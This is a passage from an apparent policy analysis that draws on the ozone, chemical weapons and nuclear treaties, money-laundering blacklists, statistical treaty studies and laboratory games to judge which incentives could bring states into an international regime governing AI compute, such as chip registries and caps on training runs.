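Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap and stable, in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. By the end of 1988, 29 states and the European Community had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, Overheid.nl).

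The ozone treaty's rules on trade with non-members tightened in steps. The 1987 text, in the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. It barred only developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members, starting in 1993. The amended version of UNEP's *Article 4* applies the export ban to every member. Members also had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-members.

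The parties to the Montreal Protocol also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A border inspector can test a refrigerator's coolant, but a clean circuit board carries no trace of the solvent. A ban on AI services from non-member countries, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team recommends, would have the same problem, because nobody can tell from a model's answer which chips produced it.

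Two other clauses are worth copying. The first lets members trade with a non-member if a meeting of the parties finds that the non-member complies fully and has reported its data. A similar clause would suit Taiwan, which a compute regime needs but may be unable to admit. The second treats a state as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so a member that accepts only the early, light duties faces trade bans on the chemicals covered by later amendments. A compute regime could similarly let a state qualify for small clusters by joining the registry, and for large ones only by accepting inspection.

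### What brought in China and India

The treaty first offered poorer countries more time. UNEP's *Article 5*, in its original form, let a developing country using less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year delay its cuts by ten years. For China, with about 1.1 billion people, that limit came to some 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of the world's CFC production in the early 1970s. Even so, the allowance did not persuade China to join.

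*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains why the trade ban was also insufficient. Countries that made no CFCs had to join the treaty to be sure of buying them, but only as long as every producer was a member. China and India could make their own and might have supplied a trading bloc outside the treaty. By one contemporary estimate, the two would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008.

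China was more exposed than this suggests. Zhao and Ortolano interviewed officials for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* and found that the ministries were divided. The chemical ministry feared for its new factories, and the planning commission thought China lacked the money and technology to switch. The light industry ministry wanted to join because refrigerators containing CFCs would otherwise lose their export markets. China also imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991. The ministries eventually agreed that China would stay out until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help.

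They got this in London in June 1990, when the parties created what became the Multilateral Fund. The Fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of obeying the treaty. A refrigerator factory could claim for converting its production line, for example, but not for an expansion it had planned anyway. According to UNEP's *Article 10*, rich countries finance the Fund on the UN's scale of contributions, and any vote needs separate majorities of rich and developing members. The sum was modest. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) put it at up to $240 million for the first three years, a quarter of it from the United States.

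China and India announced at the conference that they would seek to join. China joined in June 1991, and Zhao and Ortolano regard the Fund as its main motive. India did not join until June 1992. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) attributes the delay to resentment that rich countries had caused the problem, fear of depending on foreign chemicals, and the difficulty of finding thousands of small firms that used CFCs. India's environment ministry also saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular, while China's environmental agency gained staff and authority from running the Fund's projects. A compute regime could create similar allies within governments by paying for the national office that keeps the chip registry.

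The effects of the Fund and the trade ban are hard to separate using joining dates. Nine parties joined in 1991, 23 in 1992 and 34 in 1993. The export ban began on 1 January 1993, and twelve states joined in the three months before it. But the parties made the Fund permanent in November 1992, and several of the newcomers were new states. Malaysia and Thailand had joined in 1989 and Brazil in March 1990, before the Fund existed, so not every developing country needed the Fund to join.

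The London changes protected the recipients too. UNEP's *Article 5*, as amended, acknowledges that developing countries' compliance will depend on the promised money and technology. A state that cannot comply because the help is inadequate may notify the secretariat, and other members cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to decide how to respond. This partly answers the fear of dependence that makes states wary of shared compute.

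### Gaming, shortfalls and cheating

Paying states to comply gave some of them a reason to make compliance more expensive. In 1996 China asked the Fund to pay for converting one plant that made halons (ozone-destroying chemicals for fighting fires) while it was building others. DeSombre reports that the Fund's committee disallowed this and refused to pay for any plant built after August 1995. A regime that paid states to give up AI chips would need a similar cut-off date, or some states would buy chips just to be paid for giving them up.

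Donors were unreliable as well. In December 1994, the Fund was nearly $10 million short for eligible projects. *The phase continues* (Sharma 1995) reported that India had received just over $10 million of the $2 billion its phase-out was expected to need. UNEP now puts India's total at about $345 million. Zhao and Ortolano mention that some experts suspected rich countries of slowing their payments once developing countries had ratified. States promised shared compute would have good reason to want part of it in advance.

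The treaty also created a black market. Some poorer countries could still make CFCs legally after rich countries had stopped, and American taxes made legal supplies expensive. At some American ports in the 1990s, CFCs were the second most valuable smuggled good, after narcotics. DeSombre expected the trade to fade, because big companies distrusted impure chemicals and the old air conditioners that used CFCs would wear out. Both limits are weaker for chip smuggling, because a smuggled Nvidia chip performs as well as a legal one and demand is growing.

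Membership in the ozone treaty did not end cheating. *The atmosphere is not following protocol*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes donors' alarm when scientists found CFCs rising again after the Fund had paid for a supposedly complete phase-out. Air samples revealed the rise, but no comparable measurement would reveal a hidden training run.

### What industry contributed

DeSombre shows that CFC substitutes were largely a result of the Montreal Protocol and the expectation of limits, rather than an existing reason for the treaty's success. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when international limits looked likely. In 1988, companies announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses. Other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and firms developed them because the treaty guaranteed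 customers.

American producers supported international rules partly because they expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign rivals to escape them. The United States taxed CFCs at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and raised the tax to $5.35 by 1995, which made many substitutes cheaper than CFCs. Much of the Fund's money also went to companies in rich countries for equipment and expertise, so the donors' industries gained from the aid.

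The same inducements failed where there was no good substitute. By 2003 China had not accepted the amendments that restricted methyl bromide, a pesticide its farmers relied on, even though refusing meant losing further aid. For AI chips, the nearest thing to a substitute would be a chip that lets inspectors confirm what it is doing without slowing it down. Chipmakers have a reason to develop one if a treaty is likely to require it and their rivals will have to comply too.

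### Chemical weapons: trade limits in stages

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons completely but lets states make chemicals for peaceful purposes. It sorts the relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and restricts trade with non-members according to how dangerous and commercially useful each chemical is.

1. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no civilian use. Members could not sell these to outsiders from the day the treaty took effect, 29 April 1997.
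2. Schedule 2 covers ingredients with modest commercial uses. For three years members could sell them to non-members that certified the end use. After April 2000 they could not trade them with non-members at all.
3. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. A non-member can still buy them, but must certify the quantities, purposes and end users and promise not to pass them on, as the text on Acts Online sets out. The treaty told members to consider stricter measures after five years, but they have not imposed a ban.

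The delay gave outsiders a warning and time to join before their factories lost supplies. It also put pressure on exporters. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification partly because they would lose sales if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. Inspection rules are graded too. The thresholds for Schedule 2 sites are 10 kilograms, one tonne or ten tonnes a year, depending on the chemical, according to the annex reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

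The Chemical Weapons Convention grew from 87 member states at the start to 143 by April 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons Convention Signatories and States-Parties* (2001). *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), from the OPCW, which runs the inspections, lists 193. *Status of Participation*, from India's national authority (NACWC), gives the members' share of the world's chemical industry as about 98%. States outside the convention therefore have almost nobody to trade with in the banned chemicals, and designers of a compute regime would want the same for states that stay out of it.

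The last holdouts from the chemical weapons treaty had security reasons that trade limits could not address. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and international investigators later found that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons. Egypt has linked its refusal to join to Israel's absence from the NPT, as the New Statesman noted. A state may refuse one treaty in protest over another, and supplying it with chemicals or chips would not resolve that grievance.

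### How a compute regime compares

| | Nuclear | Ozone | Chemical weapons | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | 6–59 makers of each controlled dual-use item | Many; China alone had 12 CFC factories in 1989 | A worldwide industry | One to three firms at many steps |
| Substitutes | Other sources of electricity | Available for most uses within a few years | Rarely needed, since peaceful use stays legal | Older chips and better algorithms, but not for the largest training runs |
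| Agreement on the harm | Wide about further spread, poor about the five who keep weapons | Grew quickly after 1985 | Very wide | Disputed |
| Speed of technical change | Slow | Moderate | Fairly slow | Very fast |
| Value to the economy | High in some countries | Modest and replaceable | Small for the most restricted chemicals | Very high and rising |

A compute regime's only advantage is that it has fewer suppliers. The figures for nuclear goods and chips come from Belfield, who concludes that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated. Being able to produce the goods gives a state bargaining power. China and India got a better offer under the ozone treaty largely because they could make CFCs themselves. If Huawei or another Chinese firm becomes a large exporter of AI chips, China will gain the same kind of leverage.

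The most awkward difference between AI and the subjects of these treaties is how fast AI changes. Amending the NPT requires the agreement of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and no amendment has passed. The ozone treaty can change more easily. Two-thirds of its members can tighten the limits on a chemical it already controls, and the change binds everyone six months after formal notice, without new ratifications. Members used this power to replace a 50% cut in CFCs by 1999 with a complete phase-out by 1996. Even this process might be slow for AI, because if the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing by a factor of 4.5 a year, it will more than double during the six months' notice alone.

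The ozone analogy also fails because members of that treaty were giving up CFCs, so it became easier to keep every year as factories converted. Members of a compute regime would keep buying chips, which become more valuable as AI improves. The burden of compliance is also harder to calculate, because although an accountant can work out the cost of converting a factory or running a chip registry, nobody can work out what a country loses by not training a more capable model.

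The sums also differ. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an environmental policy institute, puts past contributions to the Multilateral Fund at about $500 million every three years, or $167 million a year. The 118 small public clusters priced in the previous section would cost about 17 times as much.

The nuclear bargain depends on inspectors being able to distinguish civilian power programmes from weapons programmes. Power reactors run on uranium that needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, and there are few enrichment plants. By contrast, the chips a hospital uses can help to train a dangerous model unmodified. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that controlling the inputs to a technology as general-purpose as AI involves significant trade-offs, and lists incentives for participation among the open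 questions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was politically the easiest of the three treaties to agree on, because most governments had little use for the weapons it banned and plenty of evidence of the harm they did to people. A cap on AI training would restrict something that governments and companies badly want, to prevent a harm that many of them doubt. A chip registry is more like the convention, since it would not restrict the ordinary use of chips.

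### What three successes cannot prove

Designers of AI treaties study these three regimes because nearly every state joined them, but successful treaties alone are a poor basis for deciding what made states join. If failed treaties also offered aid and threatened trade bans, those incentives explain less than the three successes suggest.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no ban on trade with non-members, yet it had 173 members in 2015, compared with 192 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon-control treaty*. Apparently, most states will sign a weapons ban without much inducement if they do not want the weapon and signing requires little of them. Signing did not stop the Soviet Union, which helped to found the treaty, from secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

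The inducements within each treaty also came together. By joining the ozone treaty, China gained access to the Fund, protected its refrigerator exports and won prestige. Zhao and Ortolano's interviews are good evidence that officials cared about the money, but officials who are still negotiating for more have a reason to emphasise it. Pfluger thinks money and the threat of sanctions worked in combination, and doubts other treaties can reproduce the conditions.

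These cases are more useful for showing how a plausible incentive can fail than for estimating how often one works. A trade ban did not bring in China and India while they could make the goods themselves, a written security assurance did not protect Ukraine, and a group of supplier states made an exception for a customer it wanted. One clear failure is enough to show that an incentive does not always work, but to estimate its success rate, researchers need many more cases, including states that refused an offer.

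## Statistical studies of inducements and pressure

Researchers who want to compare more than three treaties can use datasets that cover hundreds of treaties or most of the world's countries. They look for patterns, such as whether treaties that offer aid gain more members, while adjusting for other differences between the cases. A large sample makes coincidences less likely to mislead them. But states choose which treaties to join and negotiators choose the terms, so inducements are not randomly assigned, and a larger sample does not correct for that.

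### Do treaties achieve their aims?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team spent ten years on it, searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The team then pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

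Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended, while those on the environment, human rights and security mostly failed to. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed able to improve results in those other fields. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, recommends that governments use them.

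An average over such different treaties is a poor guide to any one of them. The ozone treaty phased out most of the chemicals it covered, even though results in its field are poor overall. Treaties that nearly every state has joined are also hard to evaluate statistically, because there are few non-members for comparison. And negotiators may find it easiest to agree on enforcement when governments already intend to comply, in which case studies would overstate the effect of enforcement.

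A compute regime would span these fields, since conditional chip access is a trade rule and a cap on training runs is closer to arms control. The review therefore gives some support to building the regime around trade, but it can't show that adding trade rules to a security treaty would make the treaty work better.

### States that would have complied anyway

The main problem in this research is selection, which means that the states in one group differed from the others before the treaty could affect them. Suppose that a treaty sets up a chip registry but changes nobody's behaviour. Of the 100 states deciding whether to join, 60 already intend to record every chip sale, and 50 of those join. Ten of the other 40 also join, for the prestige, but never keep any records.

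| | Record their sales | Do not | Share that record sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 members | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 40 non-members | 10 | 30 | 25% |

A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of 58 percentage points and might attribute all of it to the treaty, even though the treaty has no effect.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing each state with itself before and after joining, or by matching members to similar non-members. Both methods help, but a government's intentions are hard to measure, and it may join just when they change. South Africa, for example, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after it had dismantled its bombs.

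Selection can also hide a real effect. If a fund gives money to the states that find compliance hardest, the recipients may comply less often than other states, even though the money improved compliance in every one of them.

### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006 (*Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, 2013). They then estimated how including certain features in a treaty changed the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

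| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Aid for developing countries | +648% |
| Aid for all members | +79% |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% |

An increase of 648% means about seven and a half times as many ratifications. The effects multiply in this model, so a treaty with both numerical targets and aid for developing countries would get about five times as many ratifications (0.70 × 7.48) as a treaty with neither. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members.

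The figure for aid almost certainly overstates the effect of aid. Negotiators have most reason to offer aid when a treaty needs poorer countries to join, and in those cases they also try harder to recruit them in other ways. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but could not correct for it. The study also covers only concluded treaties, which excludes proposals too demanding to survive the negotiations.

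The results on monitoring and enforcement are weaker than they look. The margin of error around the monitoring estimate runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 43%, so the study does not rule out a substantial deterrent. The study also codes each feature only as present or absent, so a duty to submit an annual form and a right to enter a military site could both count as monitoring. Bernauer and colleagues concede that many of these provisions may be little more than nominal.

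Spilker and Koubi, two members of the same team, got a less encouraging result with different data. They followed the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000 and found that "hard" treaties deter ratification. They count dispute procedures among the hard features, although the other study found that these procedures attracted members. Because different methods produced opposite results for similar treaties, a designer should not rely on either result to predict how states would react to inspectors in their data centres.

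Spilker and Koubi also found that states are less likely to ratify when their constitutions require a legislative supermajority. The regime could not work without the United States, which would be one of the hardest states to bring in by formal treaty because two-thirds of the Senate must consent.

Trade penalties also have some statistical support. Among 647 environmental agreements, those that restrict economic activity have tended to gain more new members and more amendments. However, all these studies give every ratification the same weight, so a compute regime with 150 members would look like a great success in such a dataset even if the United States and China had both stayed out.

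### Aid that builds the wrong capability

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann tested the effects of such help in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats.

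Brown and Kaplow found a similar effect for the IAEA's own technical aid. This aid raised the probability of nuclear proliferation, which the agency exists to prevent, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's (2014) introduction to a collection of such studies.

Civilian nuclear help can contribute to a weapons programme because reactors and trained engineers are useful for both. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Such help also makes a weapons programme cheaper and quicker, which may tempt a government to start one even if it had no such plan when it asked for the reactor.

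But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first, in which case the ambition explains the aid. Politics also affects who gets aid. Governments at odds with the United States have received more from the IAEA while serving on its board, or after making concessions on nuclear weapons. Few states have ever started a weapons programme, so a handful of unusual cases can change the results a lot.

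Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often hold back a weapons programme. Cooperation gives scientists in developing countries contacts and careers elsewhere, and some of the best leave the country or the weapons work. The evidence is a case study of Yugoslavia under Tito, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) offers a broader reply. It argues that energy programmes increase a state's technical capacity but also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more damaging, because a country with power reactors depends on foreign suppliers. Miller attributes these restraints largely to governments that had worried about proliferation from the start. Fuhrmann's mechanism could still hold, because aid can add capability while its conditions discourage misuse.

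Shared compute raises the same problem, because chips bought for a hospital can also help train a dangerous model. The more useful lesson from the nuclear studies is that the form of the aid matters. A recipient that uses models through a monitored connection remains dependent on the supplier. Supplying chips without continuing control, along with staff trained to run them, is much closer to the help that worried Fuhrmann.

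### Lists of states with weak money-laundering rules

The most studied example of pressure is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of 39 members that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) explains that the FATF cannot impose sanctions itself and relies on banks to react to its lists.

1. Experts from other countries and international organisations assess a state's laws and how well it applies them, roughly every ten years.
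2. A state with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF names it publicly.
3. Most of these states go on the "grey list" for countries that have promised to fix the problems. The FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.
4. Banks have to check their customers and can pay large fines if they fail. They may therefore treat a listing as a warning, and respond by examining payments more closely, charging more or ending the business.
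5. Local banks and companies feel the cost and press their government to change the law, after which the FATF can remove the state from the list.

Morse (2019) concluded in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that this process greatly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Morse said in a later talk that about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009 and more than 100 had them six years later. Listed countries were eight times as likely as others to adopt such a law. Within five years, almost all listed countries had one, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries.

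The listed states had started further behind, so the FATF was not just listing countries that already had good laws. But a state on the grey list has promised to reform, and governments willing to make that promise may also be the most willing to act. Morse also found that the states most reliant on cross-border banking changed fastest, as one would expect if banks were applying the pressure. In the Philippines, for example, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad lobbied for reform.

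Researchers dispute whether listing costs a country money. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned the market explanation, and later reran Morse's analysis of bank lending. Morse had found a fall of about 14%, but that analysis used data from ten listed countries because the others lacked some of the economic data. With all 47 listed countries, the fall was less than 3% and no longer statistically significant. Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest that banks have many competing lists to consult and can buy better information about individual customers. On this account, governments change their laws because they believe listing will hurt them, although it mostly does not.

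By contrast, the newest estimate, from *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), is that grey-listing reduced financial inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, mainly in emerging and developing economies. Inflows recovered by only 40–70% after a country left the list. The paper compared flows shortly before and after the FATF published its decisions, and used machine learning to choose which other economic conditions to control for. Other events around the same dates could still distort these figures, but the method deals better with banks that react before the announcement.

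The two camps agree that governments fear the list but disagree about whether the fear is justified. The answer matters to anyone who wants to copy the method, because a threat based on a false belief may fail once governments examine the evidence.

### Laws passed and practice changed

Whether a state has adopted a strong law is easier to measure than whether its banks comply. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, reports that the FATF has achieved near-universal adoption of its standards. To test whether banks apply them, Findley, Nielson and Sharman approached banks around the world as fictitious clients with suspicious backgrounds. Many banks were willing to serve them, and banks in the major financial powers were among the worst.

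Even a change in the banks' behaviour would not prove that laundering had fallen, since nobody has good data on how much there is. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse reports fewer and less deadly attacks after countries adopt comprehensive laws. Morse does not claim that the laws caused the fall, because a government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other measures too. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise limit their findings to financial flows.

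Some of the pressure also falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Banks may find it cheaper to leave a small, poor country than to check customers there. Vanuatu and Nauru lost all their links to international banks for a time. The FATF has urged banks to judge each risk separately, but it does not control them.

A compute regime could make the same mistake by counting chip-registry laws. Better measures would be the share of chips that auditors can find at their registered locations and the share of disguised test customers that cloud firms turn away. These are harder to collect and would make governments that had only passed a law look worse.

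### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, used data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions over nuclear weapons. Sanctions rarely stopped a weapons programme that was already running. But in the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Since then, states that depend on the United States for trade or protection have been less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme.

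Selection can also hide a policy's success. Suppose that 30 states are considering nuclear weapons. Of these, 24 depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other six go ahead, and sanctions persuade one of them to stop. The record would include only those six cases, for a success rate of 17%, even though the policy worked on 25 of the 30 states, or 83%.

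Miller's argument shares a weakness with all research on deterrence, because nobody can observe a programme that would have started without the deterrent. Other things also changed after the 1970s, including wider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A study by Bleek and Lorber, in the collection that Gartzke and Kroenig introduce, finds that security guarantees also reduce the desire for nuclear weapons. Miller adds case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection and gave up their programmes under American pressure. Reviewers for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, praised Miller's later book for showing where to look for the effects of sanctions.

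In sanctions disputes more generally, the participation of international institutions and severe costs to the target are both reliably associated with success, whether sanctions are threatened or already in force. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief when a state agrees to a bargain. This is hard to deliver when private companies apply the pressure, as shown by the slow recovery that Lagarda and Verastegui found after countries left the grey list. A bank that has closed its business in a country may see no profit in returning.

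### Which findings could carry over to compute

The money-laundering lists are probably the easiest of these tools to copy. A compute regime could publish a list of states that fail to control chip diversion or check cloud customers. Morse's conditions for market pressure are a credible assessor and states that compete for something the market supplies. States that host data centres, or plan to, compete for chips and investment, so they should be more sensitive to a listing than other states. Chips also have far fewer sellers than bank loans do, so a listed state would have more trouble finding another supplier.

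For the list to work, chip sellers and lenders would need to face penalties for ignoring it, as banks do, or they would have little reason to turn away a profitable customer. Most suppliers would also have to accept the same list. In 2019 the European Commission proposed its own list of states with weak money-laundering controls, but member governments rejected it. A chip list that Washington wrote alone could meet similar resistance, particularly if it spared American allies. If sellers behaved like banks, they would abandon the smallest markets first, so the regime would need to protect the supply of chips to small public clusters.

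Miller's findings suggest that the threat of losing chips would work best on states that have not yet built their data centres and have no alternative to American hardware. The threat should therefore be more useful for preventing new compute havens than for closing an existing one. China resembles the insulated states in Miller's data more than it resembles South Korea or Taiwan, so the same threat would probably not make it abandon a frontier programme. A later section examines the American record of using export licences as pressure, which is a more direct test.

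The data on environmental treaties apply less well to a compute regime. They support offering aid to compute-poor states, for which joining seems much like joining an ordinary treaty, and they suggest that numerical obligations will reduce membership somewhat. They cannot be used to estimate whether the United States and China would accept a cap, because almost none of the decisions in these datasets involved a leading power giving up a technology it thought might decide its future. There have been too few such decisions for statistics to help much.

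## Laboratory games, surveys and crisis exercises

Researchers can run experiments on people, though they cannot offer chips to a random half of the world's governments and count how many join a treaty. Students play for money under different treaty rules, voters choose between hypothetical agreements, and officials and analysts act out a crisis around a table. In the games and survey experiments, researchers randomly assign the rules each participant faces, which removes the selection problem that weakens the statistical studies. However, students and voters may not behave as states do.

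### Avoiding a danger point

In a threshold game, a group suffers a loss unless its members' contributions reach a set total. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play one in groups of ten for *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Each student had €11 to buy up to 20 tokens, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every token bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged to buy a number of tokens, but neither was binding.

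If all ten students buy 15 tokens, each spends €6, receives €7.50 and ends with €12.50. A student who buys none while the others buy 15 brings the total down to 135, triggers the loss and ends with €2.75. Free-riding leaves a student worse off, so the students only have to coordinate.

In another version, a spinning wheel set the danger point between 100 and 200 tokens after everyone had paid. Within that range, each extra token cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, the buyer gained €0.20 from a token that cost €1. The whole group gained €2 from it, so this version was a prisoner's dilemma.

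When the danger point was known, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss, and the other two failed because one student in each broke a pledge. When only the size of the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20), all ten groups avoided it. When the location of the danger point was uncertain, every group suffered the loss, and only one had reduced its risk at all, to 93%. Students in these groups pledged an average of 15.8 tokens each but bought 7.7.

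Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range.

| Location of the danger point | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
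| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In theory, cooperation should collapse suddenly as the range widens. A €1 token costs its buyer €0.95 net, and when the range is w tokens wide, it reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/w. Buying is therefore worthwhile only if w is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8 tokens. Cooperation did collapse between widths of 10 and 20. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they may come from the same groups and should not count as a replication.

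The students in these games at least knew the odds, but *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty harmed coordination most when players did not know them.

### What this implies for AI

Governments are in much the same position with AI. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which developers have already passed many times without catastrophe. Nobody can say whether the danger begins at a hundred or a million times that figure, or give reliable odds. If governments behaved like the students, they would agree that a catastrophe must not happen, announce ambitious targets and then do much less than they promised.

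Results from the groups that faced an uncertain loss suggest that disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be should matter less. But the students in those groups knew they would lose at least €10, whereas some governments doubt that AI poses any such danger.

Higher stakes could make cooperation possible. If each student stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the same formula would put the point where cooperation breaks down at 100 tokens, so in theory students could cooperate even with the widest range. A government that feared human extinction might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty, but no laboratory can expose students to a comparable loss.

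The students could also make up for one another's shortfalls, whereas a single dangerous training run could defeat a cap.

Research into where the danger begins may have no effect until it is very precise. In the laboratory game, narrowing the range in which the threshold could lie from 100 tokens to 20 produced no successes. A treaty can set an exact cap, but exceeding it would not automatically cause disaster, so the members would have to penalize violations themselves.

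### Penalties for staying out

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) tested trade penalties on 600 students in groups of five. In the basic game, a player always earned three points more by not contributing. Groups could instead choose a linked game, in which contributors and non-contributors also put tariffs on each other. The linked game allows retaliation, which Nordhaus's climate club model rules out.

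When the gains from trade were small and all four other players contributed, a player in the linked game earned 14 points by contributing and 13 by refusing. If only three others contributed, the player earned 11 points by contributing and 12 by refusing. When the gains from trade were large, a player earned more points by contributing if at least three others did.

Under the unilateral procedure, one player's vote was enough to impose the linked game on everyone. Under the multilateral procedure, the linked game took effect only if four of the five players voted for it (three when trade gains were large), and those who voted for it then had to contribute for five rounds.

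| Gains from trade | Procedure | Groups that tried the linked game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Unilateral | 20 of 20 | Fewer than half coordinated successfully |
| Small | Multilateral | 15 of 20 | Successful |
| Large | Unilateral | 19 of 20 | 15 successful, 4 failed |
| Large | Multilateral | 19 of 20 | Nearly all successful |

Groups that failed under the unilateral procedure rarely recovered. A majority vote without the duty to contribute worked no better than letting one player decide. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the published version, concludes that success requires a majority that both agrees and commits.

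Chip suppliers might therefore weaken their best threat if they started refusing sales to outsiders before enough states had joined, which is another reason for a minimum-participation clause. However, the players in the game were identical, and none could produce a substitute for what it gained from trade, whereas China can make its own chips.

In the laboratory experiments reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that asking less of members did not lead more players to join. Groups did better when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. This rule might suit financial contributions to a compute regime, but if applied to limits on training, it would let the least willing member set the limit for everyone.

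*Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues) studied payments for restraint in a game where one player's excess could harm the others. In theory the payments should have worked, but they had only a modest effect, especially with many parties. Paying several states not to train large models could have a similarly limited effect.

### What voters prefer

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of imaginary agreements and ask which they prefer. The agreements' features vary randomly and independently, so researchers can separate the effect of each one. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012), a draft paper, reports an experiment with 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom and 2,500 in the United States. The figures below come from that draft, and the published paper, *Mass Support for Global Climate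 Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), reports the same pattern.

| Change in the climate agreement | Effect on the chance that a respondent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 1% of GDP | −10 percentage points |
| 80 member countries instead of 20 | +9 |
| 160 member countries instead of 20 | +15 |
| Costs shared by current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to +7 |
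| Medium penalty for missing targets, instead of none | −2 |
| High penalty, instead of none | −5 |

A low penalty, equal to about $11 a month for an American household, raised support slightly overall, but not in the United States or the United Kingdom. Respondents also preferred monitoring by an independent commission to having governments monitor themselves.

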